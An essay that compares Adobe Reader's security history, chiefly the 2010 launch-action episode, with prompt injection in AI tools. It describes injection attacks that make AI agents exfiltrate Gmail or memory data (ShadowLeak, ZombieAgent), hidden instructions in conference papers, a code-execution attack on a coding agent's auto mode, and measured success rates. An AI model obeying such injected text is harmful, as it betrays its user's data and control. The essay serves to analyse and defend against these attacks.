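# Does the history of PDF reader security offer a model for removing risky capabilities from AI tools?

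## What a PDF reader and an AI tool can be made to do

Adobe introduced the Portable Document Format, or PDF, in 1993 so that a document would look the same on any computer. The best-known program for opening PDF files is Adobe's own Adobe Reader, now called Acrobat Reader. Over the years, Adobe added forms, scripts, video and links to other files. Attackers learned to use these features, and errors in the code behind them, to harm people who opened the files. Adobe fixed errors, added warnings, blocked certain file types, switched features off and eventually limited the program's access to the rest of the computer.

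Companies that sell AI tools now take similar steps. An AI tool here means a product built around a language model (a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more text). It may be a chat assistant, a browser that clicks through web pages for its user, or a coding agent that edits files and runs commands.

PDF readers and AI tools are comparable because both read material from strangers and can act on what they read. A plain-text viewer also opens strangers' files, but it can only display them. PDF readers have a longer security history, which may offer lessons for AI tools. The most interesting part of that history is capability removal, which means taking away something a product can do, for everyone or by default, instead of fixing each way it can be abused.

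PDF readers and AI tools have also started to merge. Since April 2026, Adobe has let people edit PDFs by typing requests to an AI assistant in Acrobat, and it later added a "productivity agent" for complex documents (Adobe, 2026).

### Actions and triggers

An action is an instruction inside a PDF that the reader program carries out. Adobe's *Applying actions and scripts to PDFs*, a help page for people who make documents, lists sixteen actions. They include jumping to a page, playing a sound, opening a web link, sending form data to an address, opening another file and running a script.

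Every action needs a trigger, such as a click on a link. A button usually triggers its action when the user releases the mouse, which Adobe prefers because the user has a last chance to drag the pointer away. Actions can also run when a page comes into view, or when someone opens, prints or closes the document. Attackers want these triggers because the user doesn't decide whether the action runs.

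*Processing Dangerous Paths* (Müller, Noss and colleagues, 2021) counts 18 types of action in the 1,300-page PDF specification. Most are harmless, but the paper marks eight as sensitive because they could lead, directly or indirectly, to a file or a network address.

One of the eight is the launch action, a PDF instruction for the reader program to open another file or start another program. A company can use it to link a report to the spreadsheet behind it, so that a click opens the spreadsheet in the right program. The specification contains no security advice about the launch action, and Müller and colleagues describe the result as "command execution by design".

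JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages, is also on their list. PDF forms commonly use it to format, calculate and check data, for example to add up a column or reject a date that does not exist. Adobe's *JavaScript Controls*, a guide for administrators, ranks it among Reader's "most powerful features". That power also makes it risky, because a script can add new elements to a document, and those elements can carry actions of their own.

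### Errors and features

A vulnerability is an error that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend. US-CERT's *Adobe Flash, Reader, and Acrobat Vulnerability*, a US government warning from June 2010, describes a typical one. Reader contained a copy of Flash, Adobe's technology for animation and video, and attackers were already using an error in Flash that let a malicious document run their code. Such errors still turn up. Malwarebytes' *Simply opening a PDF could trigger this Adobe Reader zero-day* (2026) describes a PDF that read files Reader should not have had access to and sent them to an attacker. No legitimate user wants this behaviour, so fixing the error removes nothing useful.

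A dangerous feature is a function that works as designed but that an attacker can use to harm the user. The clearest case is the launch action, which Stevens (2010) used in *Escape From PDF* to start a program from inside a document "without exploiting any vulnerability". Adobe Reader asked the user for approval first, though Stevens could control part of the message. Foxit Reader, a competing program, did not ask. *No Escape From PDF* (Stevens, 2010) reports that Adobe restricted the action three months later, in version 9.3.3.

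The sorting is not always this neat. According to decalage.info, people had known since 2000 that the launch action was a security problem, yet Stevens's demonstration received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One could defend the number because the dialog contained an error. It let an attacker write part of the warning, which its makers had not intended. A patch, meaning a change to software that corrects a particular flaw, could repair the dialog, but the launching itself was not an error, so Adobe could only restrict the function, remove it or accept the risk.

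Müller and colleagues tested 28 PDF programs with documents that abused only legitimate functions or ambiguities in the format, and 26 of the programs failed at least one test. A program could fail a test merely by freezing, but six programs started other software without the user's permission. Among real attacks, the Peachy virus of 2001 misused PDF features, while the malware of the following years relied mostly on programming errors. The researchers also found 1,325 CVE entries since 2003 for the programs they tested, including 73 for vulnerabilities that allowed an attacker to run code.

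### How an AI tool acts

A language model by itself only produces text. It affects anything else through a tool call, a request by the model that the surrounding software act, for example open a page or run a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence for its model Claude:

1. The developer describes the available tools and the inputs each one takes, and the software sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's request.
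2. The model produces either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs.
3. Ordinary software reads the request and performs the operation, on the developer's side or, for some tools such as web search, on Anthropic's servers.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation as further text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model can request an action, but in Anthropic's words it "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same process. So there is always a gap between the request and the action, where conventional code can check the request, ask the user about it or refuse it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats the software around the model as a natural place for such controls. A PDF reader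 has a similar gap between reading an action and performing it.

### When a document contains instructions

When someone asks an AI assistant to summarize a research paper, the model receives the request and the paper as one run of text. If the paper contains an instruction addressed to AI systems, the model may follow it. Placing text in content so that an AI system will read it and follow it as an instruction is called prompt injection.

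In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, deliberately put a harmless hidden instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models, and the organisers wanted to catch those who did anyway. The instruction, which a model could read but a human reader would not see, was to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers drew each pair at random from 170,000 phrases, which made an accidental match very unlikely. In their trials, most models complied more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews this way, about 1% of the total, even though the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

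Another conference, NeurIPS, set a similar trap the same year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who converted a paper to another format, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted the text.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often a real attack would work, since a model has little reason to refuse a request for two bland phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts OpenAI knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also describes a 2025 attack, an email disguised as office business, that worked half the time in testing.

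An odd phrase in a summary hurts nobody, but an assistant that can also read the user's inbox and send mail can be made to do harm. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages and forward them. This is data exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to an outsider. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three ingredients for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A tool that only summarises has just the second. Its model may be as easy to trick as the email assistant's, but it has no access to private data and no way to send it out.

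The PDF attacks worked in much the same way as attacks on AI tools. An attack succeeded when an unbroken path led from a trigger, through an action, to a file or an address, and Müller and colleagues could stop it by blocking the path or by having the program ask the user. The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that in both settings a defender can block the path without first recognising the attack.

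It is harder to say whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. David C calls it one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, but his argument supports the opposite view. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs a stranger's data as a command, and developers can prevent this by keeping data and commands apart. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the problem may never go away completely. Willison adds that following instructions in ordinary language is what makes these models useful. On this view, prompt injection looks more like the abuse of a dangerous feature than an error that can be patched.

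### The possible responses

Vendors have six broad responses, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it changes in a PDF reader | What it changes in an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The faulty code | The model, through retraining, or the code around it |
| Warn | The step between an action and its execution | The step between a tool call and its execution |
| Filter | The rules on which files or addresses an action may reach | The checks on incoming text or on tool calls |
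| Switch off by default | A setting | A setting, or the set of tools active at the start |
| Remove | The code for the feature | The tool, or the model itself if the skill lies there |
| Isolate | What the whole program can reach on the computer | What the software that executes tool calls can reach |

The word "patch" means different things for PDF readers and AI tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses it for fixes to its AI browser. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, one such update consisted of a newly trained model and additional security measures. Retraining can make a model less likely to follow a certain kind of bait, but engineers can't identify a faulty line of code and show that they have removed it.

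Warnings leave the decision to the user. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's safeguard either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. The Frontier Model Forum worries that people will click through such prompts, making the oversight illusory.

A filter can use a denylist, which blocks the listed items and permits everything else, or an allowlist, which permits the listed items and either blocks everything else or refers it to the user. Adobe lets attachments open in other programs unless their type is on a denylist, and offers a stricter setting that never lets them open in other programs. David C advises against using denylists to filter text going into a model, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

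Turning a feature off by default and deleting it both remove a capability, but a user can reverse the first. A restricted mode is an optional setting that turns off a group of risky features, so it leaves anyone who doesn't choose it exposed. Isolation relies on a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network connections a program can reach. It comes last because it constrains everything the program does, including what it does through errors nobody has found yet. Users may well notice a sandbox less than the loss of a favourite feature.

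Several defenses can be used together. For the 2010 Flash flaw, US-CERT recommended installing the patch, disabling Flash and JavaScript in Reader, and making the browser ask before opening a PDF.

### Separate parts and trained skills

That same notice shows that a reader's features could be disabled separately. Flash and 3D support were in their own files, which a user could delete or rename to remove those functions while keeping the rest of the program. Users could also turn off JavaScript, and Adobe lets administrators restrict individual JavaScript functions.

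A vendor can likewise remove an AI tool's connections to the outside world separately. Anthropic notes that a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one, so removing the tool removes the ability. Summarising and translating need no tool. The model learned them in training, along with some skills that could do harm, and none of these skills is stored in a separate file that a vendor could delete. Training in the use of tools also stays in the model after a developer disconnects them. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for running commands and editing files.

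The history of PDF reader security applies most directly to what an AI tool is connected to. It applies much less clearly to what the tool's model has learned to do, and this is the main place to test whether the analogy holds.

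## Fixing one flaw at a time

Around 2008, PDFs became popular with attackers. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, collected the malicious files that attackers had emailed to chosen victims. PDFs made up about 29% of these files in 2008, behind Word documents, and about 49% in the first months of 2009, more than any other type.

Adobe responded mainly by patching flaws. In 2009 it began publishing Reader's security updates every three months, on dates announced in advance so that companies could plan to test and install them. Attackers had no reason to wait for those dates. After US-CERT warned about Flash in early June 2010, Adobe fixed Flash itself within about a week but did not fix the copy inside Reader until 29 June, even after bringing forward an update planned for July.

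A patch protects only the people who install it, and publicity about the flaw puts everyone else at greater risk. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, offers ready-made attacks that people with little skill can run. In Threatpost's *Driving Up the Cost of Exploit Development Becomes a Key Defensive Strategy*, Brad Arkin, who was in charge of product security at Adobe, said the company would see a few attacks a day on a new vulnerability. Once Metasploit included an attack on it, the number jumped to 5,000 a day and kept climbing.

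### Arkin's argument about cost

Arkin was speaking at a conference in Cancún in February 2012, and his main point was that patching should not be the centre of Adobe's strategy. "My goal isn't to find and fix every security bug," he said. He wanted to make exploits more expensive to write. (An exploit is a working attack that makes use of a vulnerability.)

Arkin's first reason was that there are always more errors to fix. In a later talk, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Adobe CSO*, he put the code at tens of millions of lines and said that fixing a bug costs a hundred to a thousand times as much as finding it. Repairs also create new bugs. Adobe had fixed thousands of bugs in version 9 and, by Arkin's account in Dark Reading's *Adobe Calls For Defensive Approach In Security Research* (2012), damaged a lot of code it should have left alone. Attackers had written exploits for only about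 two dozen vulnerabilities in Adobe products over the previous 24 months, so most of the repair work went into errors that, as far as Adobe knew, nobody was exploiting.

The rest of the argument is about attackers' budgets. Writing the first exploit for a new vulnerability takes great skill, and Arkin thought that state-funded groups did most of it. Adapting an existing exploit is cheap, so ordinary criminals wait for someone else to write the first one. Using a new exploit also risks exposing it, because the victim receives a copy and may find it. If a vendor can make the first exploit expensive enough to develop, well-funded attackers choose other targets and criminals have no exploit to adapt.

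Adobe made Reader harder to exploit with general defenses, which don't require anyone to find the underlying error first. One shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory, so that an exploit can't easily find them. Another stops the computer from running stored data as code. In version 10, Adobe also put Reader in a sandbox, so that an attacker needed a second exploit to get out.

Arkin offered version 10 as proof. He said exploits stopped appearing and criminals moved the same malicious code into Microsoft Office files. Arkin was an Adobe executive describing Adobe's own success, and "stopped" is too strong, because in the same talk he acknowledged a rash of new attacks on Flash and Reader earlier that year. It is still plausible that financially motivated criminals went after easier targets, though that didn't help Office users.

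### The case for fixing bugs anyway

The security company ACROS Security replied to the Cancún talk a few days later. Its *Should We Be Focusing On Vulnerabilities Or Exploits?* (2012) accepts that the general defenses work and that a vendor forced to choose should choose them, but it objects to the vendor then fixing only the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. A vendor can establish that a vulnerability exists, but not that nobody is exploiting it, since most break-ins probably go undetected. Arkin's count of two dozen exploited vulnerabilities is open to this objection because it leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

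Unfixed errors also accumulate behind the general defense. They do little harm while it holds, but an attacker who gets through it has many vulnerabilities to choose from. For example, ACROS was about to demonstrate an attack on Reader that ran code outside the new sandbox, and had reported the flaw to Adobe in January. Chris Evans of Google replied to Arkin that good practice means both sandboxing a program and fixing its bugs aggressively.

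The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. ACROS Security knew from experience that Adobe was still finding and fixing bugs, and thought people had misunderstood Arkin. The two sides still disagreed about what engineers should work on next. Both also assumed that a correct patch fixes the error it was written for, which is much harder to assume about an AI tool.

### Two fixes for ChatGPT

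In 2025, three researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated an attack they called ShadowLeak. A single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which gathers material from many sources to answer a question, send private data from a user's Gmail inbox to an outsider. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network would not have seen it leave, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains.

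OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter the web addresses it opens, which closed the route the stolen data had taken. One of the three, Zvika Babo, then found a way to get the data out while obeying the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes this second attack. The attack could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, so that later conversations leaked data too. OpenAI had already limited how ChatGPT could combine memory with connected accounts, but the limit had a gap.

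Babo reported the problem on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days. OpenAI added a further restriction on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Adobe was faster in June 2010, taking about four weeks, but it was responding to attacks already under way, while Radware reported only its own demonstrations.

OpenAI did have one large advantage, which is that ChatGPT runs on the company's servers, so a fix can reach every user without anyone installing anything. OpenAI had closed the hole more than three weeks before Radware published. The surge that Arkin saw after a Metasploit release depends on many unpatched machines, which a hosted service doesn't have. Coding agents that run on the user's computer are closer to Reader in this respect.

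Unlike an ordinary patch, OpenAI's first fix did not fix the underlying weakness. It blocked one way of getting the data out, but ChatGPT would still follow instructions in a stranger's email, so Babo only had to find another way to extract the data. A Reader patch would have failed in the same way if it had stopped a malicious PDF from contacting one address but left the faulty code in place.

### Why there may be no patch for prompt injection

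Fixing the weakness itself would mean ensuring that a model never takes a stranger's text as an instruction. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that this will ever be fully possible, because a language model lacks the boundary between data and commands that protects a database from SQL injection.

Developers create that boundary with parameterised queries. They write the database command in advance and leave blanks for the values. Whatever a stranger types goes into a blank, and the database can never treat it as part of the command. This works for every input, including those nobody has thought of yet. An engineer can confirm the separation by inspecting the code.

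In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developer can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or scan the CV for suspicious sentences. These measures can make the wrong answer less likely, but they don't rule it out, because any marking is more text for the model to take into account.

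David C therefore prefers an older term from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone with less. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a suitable use of a language model.

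He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. It was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protecting them. It took about a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults.

The argument convincingly shows that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance the way a parameterised query guarantees a database's, but not that the failure rate must stay high. If training brought successful attacks down to one in a billion attempts, few people would care about the missing guarantee. So the practical question is how low the rate has become, and against what kind of attacker.

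### How often attacks succeed now

Results on standard tests have improved greatly over the past year. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into AI models, and turns the best attacks into benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, worked 4.7% of the time. An attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. By July 2026, The Decoder was reporting a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

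Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September document on the model's abilities and risks, reports a still lower figure of 1.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The best result from another developer was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

In the same chart, however, Opus 5 scored 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. The newer version of the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other changes to the test may explain some of the rise, but a score on a fixed set of attacks depends on which attacks are included. Anthropic itself warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

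For this reason Anthropic also uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains it on the same scenarios used in the test, which real attackers could not do, and gives it 200 attempts at each coding scenario. The extra safeguards in the table are probes that check tool results for anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test also uses a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

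| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks used | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from competitions | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, original version | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, stronger version | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
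| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

The model's resistance varies widely with the setting and the attacker. Even the 12.80% figure understates the risk, because it is a share of all attempts and an attacker needs to succeed only once. With the probes switched on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Earlier results from coding tests have proved a poor guide to later ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance of a break-in by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Against Opus 5, a later model, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its coding attempts, while computer use had become one of the safest settings. The February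 coding result therefore depended a good deal on the attacks used that month.

Tests by outsiders support the same conclusion. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a filter approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test this mode with Opus 5. The company ran attacks in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none succeeded. A security researcher known as wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then built an attack specifically for that product. When the user asked only for a summary of a website, the attacker's code ran on the user's machine in 60–80% of trials.

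The sample was small. The two results don't contradict each other, because Trajectory Labs measured how well a range of attacks worked on average, while wunderwuzzi looked for one that worked and repeated it, as a real attacker would.

Other developers' figures are harder to assess. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to attacks in the user's own message and 97.13% for attacks in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 attacks from outside content succeeded. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, lists successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

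### Is training a patch for the whole class?

Training a model to resist thousands of injected instructions also helps it resist many that it has never seen, in other wordings and other kinds of document, whereas a patch for one faulty function in Reader left every other faulty function as it was. The best evidence comes from the stronger coding test, in which Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the requests itself and none of those attacks succeeded. Every successful attack came from requests that the product had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

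The product does this when a separate filter, which Anthropic built to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1, suspects that a request is about hacking. In this test, the filter sent about 64% of requests to a model that was easier to trick. This is a close parallel to Reader's copy of Flash, since in both cases the vendor had a better version of a component but its product went on using an older one. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

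The 2,826 failures don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The filter may have removed the most dangerous requests before Fable 5.1 saw them. Gray Swan also trained the original version of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new one. If it built the stronger version in the same way, nobody in this test adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1. The stronger version did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 without help from an older model.

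Resistance also does not rise steadily from model to model, as it would if training fixed the problem permanently. When both models ran without safeguards, the browser attacks had a success rate of 0.28% against Claude Sonnet 5, lower than their rate against Fable 5.1, a larger model. Adobe could keep the corrected code from a good patch in every later version of Reader, but a developer that trains a new model has to produce and measure the resistance again.

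Training looks much more like the general defenses Arkin favoured than like a patch. It makes a whole class of attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness, and his reasoning about attackers' budgets mostly carries over. An attacker who needs 200 attempts is easier to catch than one who needs a single attempt, particularly if the developer follows David C's advice to log failed tool calls. A vendor that finds a working attack can also train the next model to resist it.

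But an attacker can spread the 200 attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an AI agent that summarises the mail. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, about one of those agents would follow the email's instructions. That rate is an average over many attacks, so an attacker who tested several first and sent the best would probably succeed more often.

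ACROS's warning also applies to AI tools. If a developer relies on the model's resistance to attacks and connects it to more and more tools, whoever finds the next successful attack can use them all. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use.

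## How Adobe restricted the launch action in 2010

Adobe Reader already refused to run programs embedded in a PDF. On 29 March 2010 Didier Stevens, a Belgian security consultant, showed that he could run one anyway through the launch action. Turning off JavaScript would not have helped, because his method did not use it. Stevens thought that Adobe could not patch Reader in the usual way, since he was only using the PDF specification creatively. The user's only remaining protection was the warning that Reader showed before launching a program.

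He had first looked at the launch action about two years earlier but dropped the idea when Reader displayed a warning. When he tried again in March 2010, the dialog had changed, and he found that he could now influence its text. Prince (2010) reports this history and Adobe's first reply in *Researcher Exploits Adobe Reader Without Security Vulnerability*, an article for the technology site eWeek. Wiebke Lips, an Adobe spokesperson, said the warning was enough because its "strong wording" advised people to open the file only if they trusted its source. She added that some users relied on the function.

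Stevens thought Adobe should disable the launch action. He said a quick fix would be to delete the code that recognises the launch instruction, though he had no idea how many harmless PDFs contained one. This mattered because Adobe's eventual decision depended on how many customers would lose functionality.

### The warning and the optional setting

Adobe's first position depended on the warning being effective. In *Adobe Releases Guidance for Launch Functionality Mitigation in Acrobat and Reader*, a notice from early April, US-CERT explained why the warning was easy to get past. An attacker could manipulate the part of the dialog meant to show the file's name. The dialog also selected the option to continue by default, and users could tell Reader not to warn them again.

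Adobe disagreed about which option was selected by default. Its blog post of 6 April, *PDF "/Launch" Social Engineering Attack* (2010), said the default was not to run the file. Even if Adobe was right, a careful user who read the warning might have been reading text written by the attacker.

The same post told worried users that they could clear a checkbox in Reader that let attachments other than PDFs open in other programs. On the same day, Stevens reported that clearing it also disabled the launch action. Reader therefore already had a way to turn the action off completely, but the action was on by default, so users who didn't know about the checkbox remained exposed. Adobe said it might change the function in one of its quarterly updates. *Adobe Recommends Mitigations for PDF Security Attack* (Prince, 2010) reports that the company knew of no real attacks at that point.

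The switch did not always work when companies tried to set it for all their users at once. *Adobe launch issue response/work around* (Hofman, 2010) passed on Adobe's advice to readers of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, and one of them replied that the company-wide setting failed in most cases. The checkbox appeared cleared and greyed out, but Adobe Reader still offered to launch programs until the user opened the preferences and clicked OK. The same person had reported this to Adobe, which said it had logged a bug. The control meant to turn off a dangerous feature had an ordinary programming error, and an administrator who only looked at the checkbox would not have noticed it.

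### Criminal use in April

Adobe released its next quarterly update on 13 April without changing the launch action. According to Softpedia's *Adobe Finally Fixes Launch Bug*, antivirus companies began to report attacks the same day.

The attackers sent emails about a missed parcel that appeared to come from Royal Mail, the British postal service. In SC Media's *Zeus exploiting PDF “Launch” feature*, the security company M86 describes an attached PDF invoice that would install Zeus, a program that steals data such as online banking details. Websense (2010), another security company, had seen more than 2,200 of the emails by 15 April, though that figure doesn't show how many people approved the launch and infected their computers.

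The attackers probably didn't need Stevens's work. HD Moore, the founder of Metasploit, told eWeek that the toolkit had supported attacks through the launch action since August 2009. Prince (2010) reports in *Adobe Considers Next Step While Zeus Exploits PDF Security Issue* that the Royal Mail campaign appeared to use that older Metasploit module. Stevens had added the technique for hiding the real command from the user.

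Criminals were using a manipulated warning before the end of the month. SonicWall's *New PDF malware spam* (2010) describes emails of 28 April that claimed to come from the administrator of the recipient's mail system and to explain new mailbox settings. The warning dialog contained an instruction to click a button to view the document, but the command that the click would run was out of sight.

An accurate warning would have helped against the mailbox emails, because it would have shown that the PDF was trying to start something. It would have helped less against the Royal Mail emails, which relied on a convincing story and a misleading file name. Moore pointed out that a launch at least needed the user's approval, while many earlier vulnerabilities in Reader had needed nothing from the user.

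### What version 9.3.3 blocked

Adobe changed the launch action on 29 June 2010, in versions 9.3.3 and 8.2.3 of Reader and Acrobat. The first change was to the warning, where, according to Softpedia, Adobe replaced the free-text area with three fixed choices so that a document could no longer insert its own instructions.

The second change was a denylist. Reader now refused to launch programs and certain other file types, and showed an error message instead of asking the user. Steve Gottwals, the product manager for Reader, told organisations that relied on the old behaviour to turn it back on, according to SC Media's *New versions of Reader, Acrobat close publicized flaws*.

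Adobe chose a denylist over switching off the opening of other file types by default. Accounts of the update often get this wrong. Stevens (2010), in *Quickpost*, wrote that besides fixing the dialog, Adobe had "disabled by default" the launch action, and news sites repeated the claim. A few days later, Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, said the company had considered that change but rejected it because it would hurt a significant part of the customer base by "breaking existing workflows".

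The mistake is understandable because Stevens's own document tried to start a program. Programs were on the denylist, so in his test the whole launch action seemed to be disabled. The denylist would not have blocked a document that linked to a spreadsheet.

| File that the PDF tries to open | Before the update | After the update, by default |
|---|---|---|
| A program, script or other type on the denylist | Warning that the document could partly rewrite; the user could approve | Error message; the user cannot approve |
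| A type that Adobe has neither allowed nor prohibited | The same warning | Warning with fixed text; the user can approve |
| Any type other than PDF, if the user has cleared the checkbox | Blocked | Blocked |

The change puzzled some users. In the comments on Krebs on Security's *Security update for Adobe Acrobat Reader* (2010), an article by a security journalist, one reader described a message that named the blocked program and called the action "currently disallowed by your system administrator", though most people at home have no system administrator. Another reader had found Adobe's advice to re-enable the function but could not find out how.

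Adobe described the update more carefully than the headlines did. In its June security bulletin, which Red Hat copied into its bug tracker, Adobe wrote that the update "resolves" several memory errors but only "mitigates" the launch attack.

### The bypass and the August repair

The day after the update, a researcher at the Vietnamese antivirus company Bkis published a way to get a program past the denylist.

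Adobe replied that if an attacker did this, the new warning would still appear and nothing would run without the user's permission. CRN's *Adobe Reader, Acrobat Update Fails To Address Critical 'Launch' Vulnerability* reports this reply, along with Adobe's reminder that administrators could edit the denylist themselves. Bkis still called the remaining risk large. Arkin conceded that a denylist alone was "not a perfect solution" but said it lowered the risk without disrupting customers who depended on the launch action. *Adobe PDF Security Issue Still Exploitable, Researchers Say* (Prince, 2010) contains his fuller statement.

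Ullrich, who ran the Internet Storm Center's diary that day, agreed with Adobe on one point, that users now had "a fighting chance" of refusing because attackers could no longer rewrite the warning.

Adobe released the repair on 19 August, in versions 9.3.4 and 8.2.4. JVN's *Adobe Reader and Acrobat Vulnerabilities (CVE-2010-1240, APSB10-17, TA10-231A)* (2010), a Japanese government-backed record, dates the bypass to 30 June, so Adobe took 50 days. The update came outside Adobe's quarterly schedule and also fixed a memory error that a researcher had presented at the Black Hat security conference. Qualys' *Adobe Patches Reader/Acrobat on Windows, Mac and Unix* (2010) describes the launch repair as a further improvement on the June one. In its bulletin, as quoted by Danen (2010), Adobe claimed only that the August updates "further mitigate" the attack.

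Of the two June changes, the corrected dialog kept working even against the Bkis bypass, but the denylist, which was meant to remove part of a working feature, failed within a day. An attacker who got past the denylist still had to persuade the user, as attackers had tried to do with the Royal Mail emails.

### Foxit's fix and the question of who used the feature

Foxit Reader was initially less safe than Adobe Reader because it gave no warning before launching a program. On 31 March Stevens (2010) reported that his program ran in Foxit as soon as someone opened the document. Foxit released a new version the next day. Its *Security Release* (2010) called the behaviour a security vulnerability, a term Adobe had avoided for its own product.

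Foxit's fix was a dialog that asked for permission before each launch, as Dormann (2010) confirmed for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws. Foxit told eWeek that this added a layer of safety while keeping the program in line with the PDF standard (Prince, 2010, *Adobe Discusses PDF Attack as Foxit Adds Warning*). Compliance constrained both companies, since the standard includes the launch action and a reader that ignores it doesn't fully support the format. Foxit responded quickly, but the update only brought it to where Adobe had been in March, when Adobe's critics were already calling a warning inadequate.

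Stevens had needed a special version of his document for Foxit, because Foxit handled arguments incorrectly. (Arguments are extra information that a program receives when it starts, such as the name of a file to work on.) As a side effect, the update stopped the special version from working, but the document he had made for Adobe Reader now worked in Foxit too, evidently because Foxit had changed how it passed arguments.

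Stevens concluded from this that nobody was using the launch action with arguments in Foxit Reader. He reasoned that anyone using it in the standard way would have found that Foxit didn't support it properly, complained, and got the problem fixed long before. He also reasoned that Foxit would not have broken its own non-standard way if people had been using it.

The first half of this argument is fairly convincing, though people often put up with a broken feature or switch programs without telling the vendor. The second half is weaker, because it assumes Foxit knew what its users were doing and checked before releasing the update. Foxit produced the update within days and might have missed a small group of users.

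Stevens's reasoning doesn't refute Arkin, who was talking about Adobe's customers and about opening other file types in general. A link that opens a spreadsheet in its usual program doesn't need to pass that program any arguments, so Foxit's users could have been opening plenty of ordinary files. And a company that had built its paperwork around launch actions would probably have used Adobe's software.

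Arkin gave no figures for the "significant part" of the customer base, and outsiders couldn't check his claim. A number would have been useful because Adobe had a commercial reason to keep its large customers happy, though that doesn't make the claim false. Researchers didn't survey support for the launch action and its use until 2021, long after Adobe had to decide.

Adobe restricted the launch action by file type, but the two men's evidence together suggests another option. If almost nobody needed arguments, a vendor could have removed those and still let the action open documents.

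### Adobe's lists then and now

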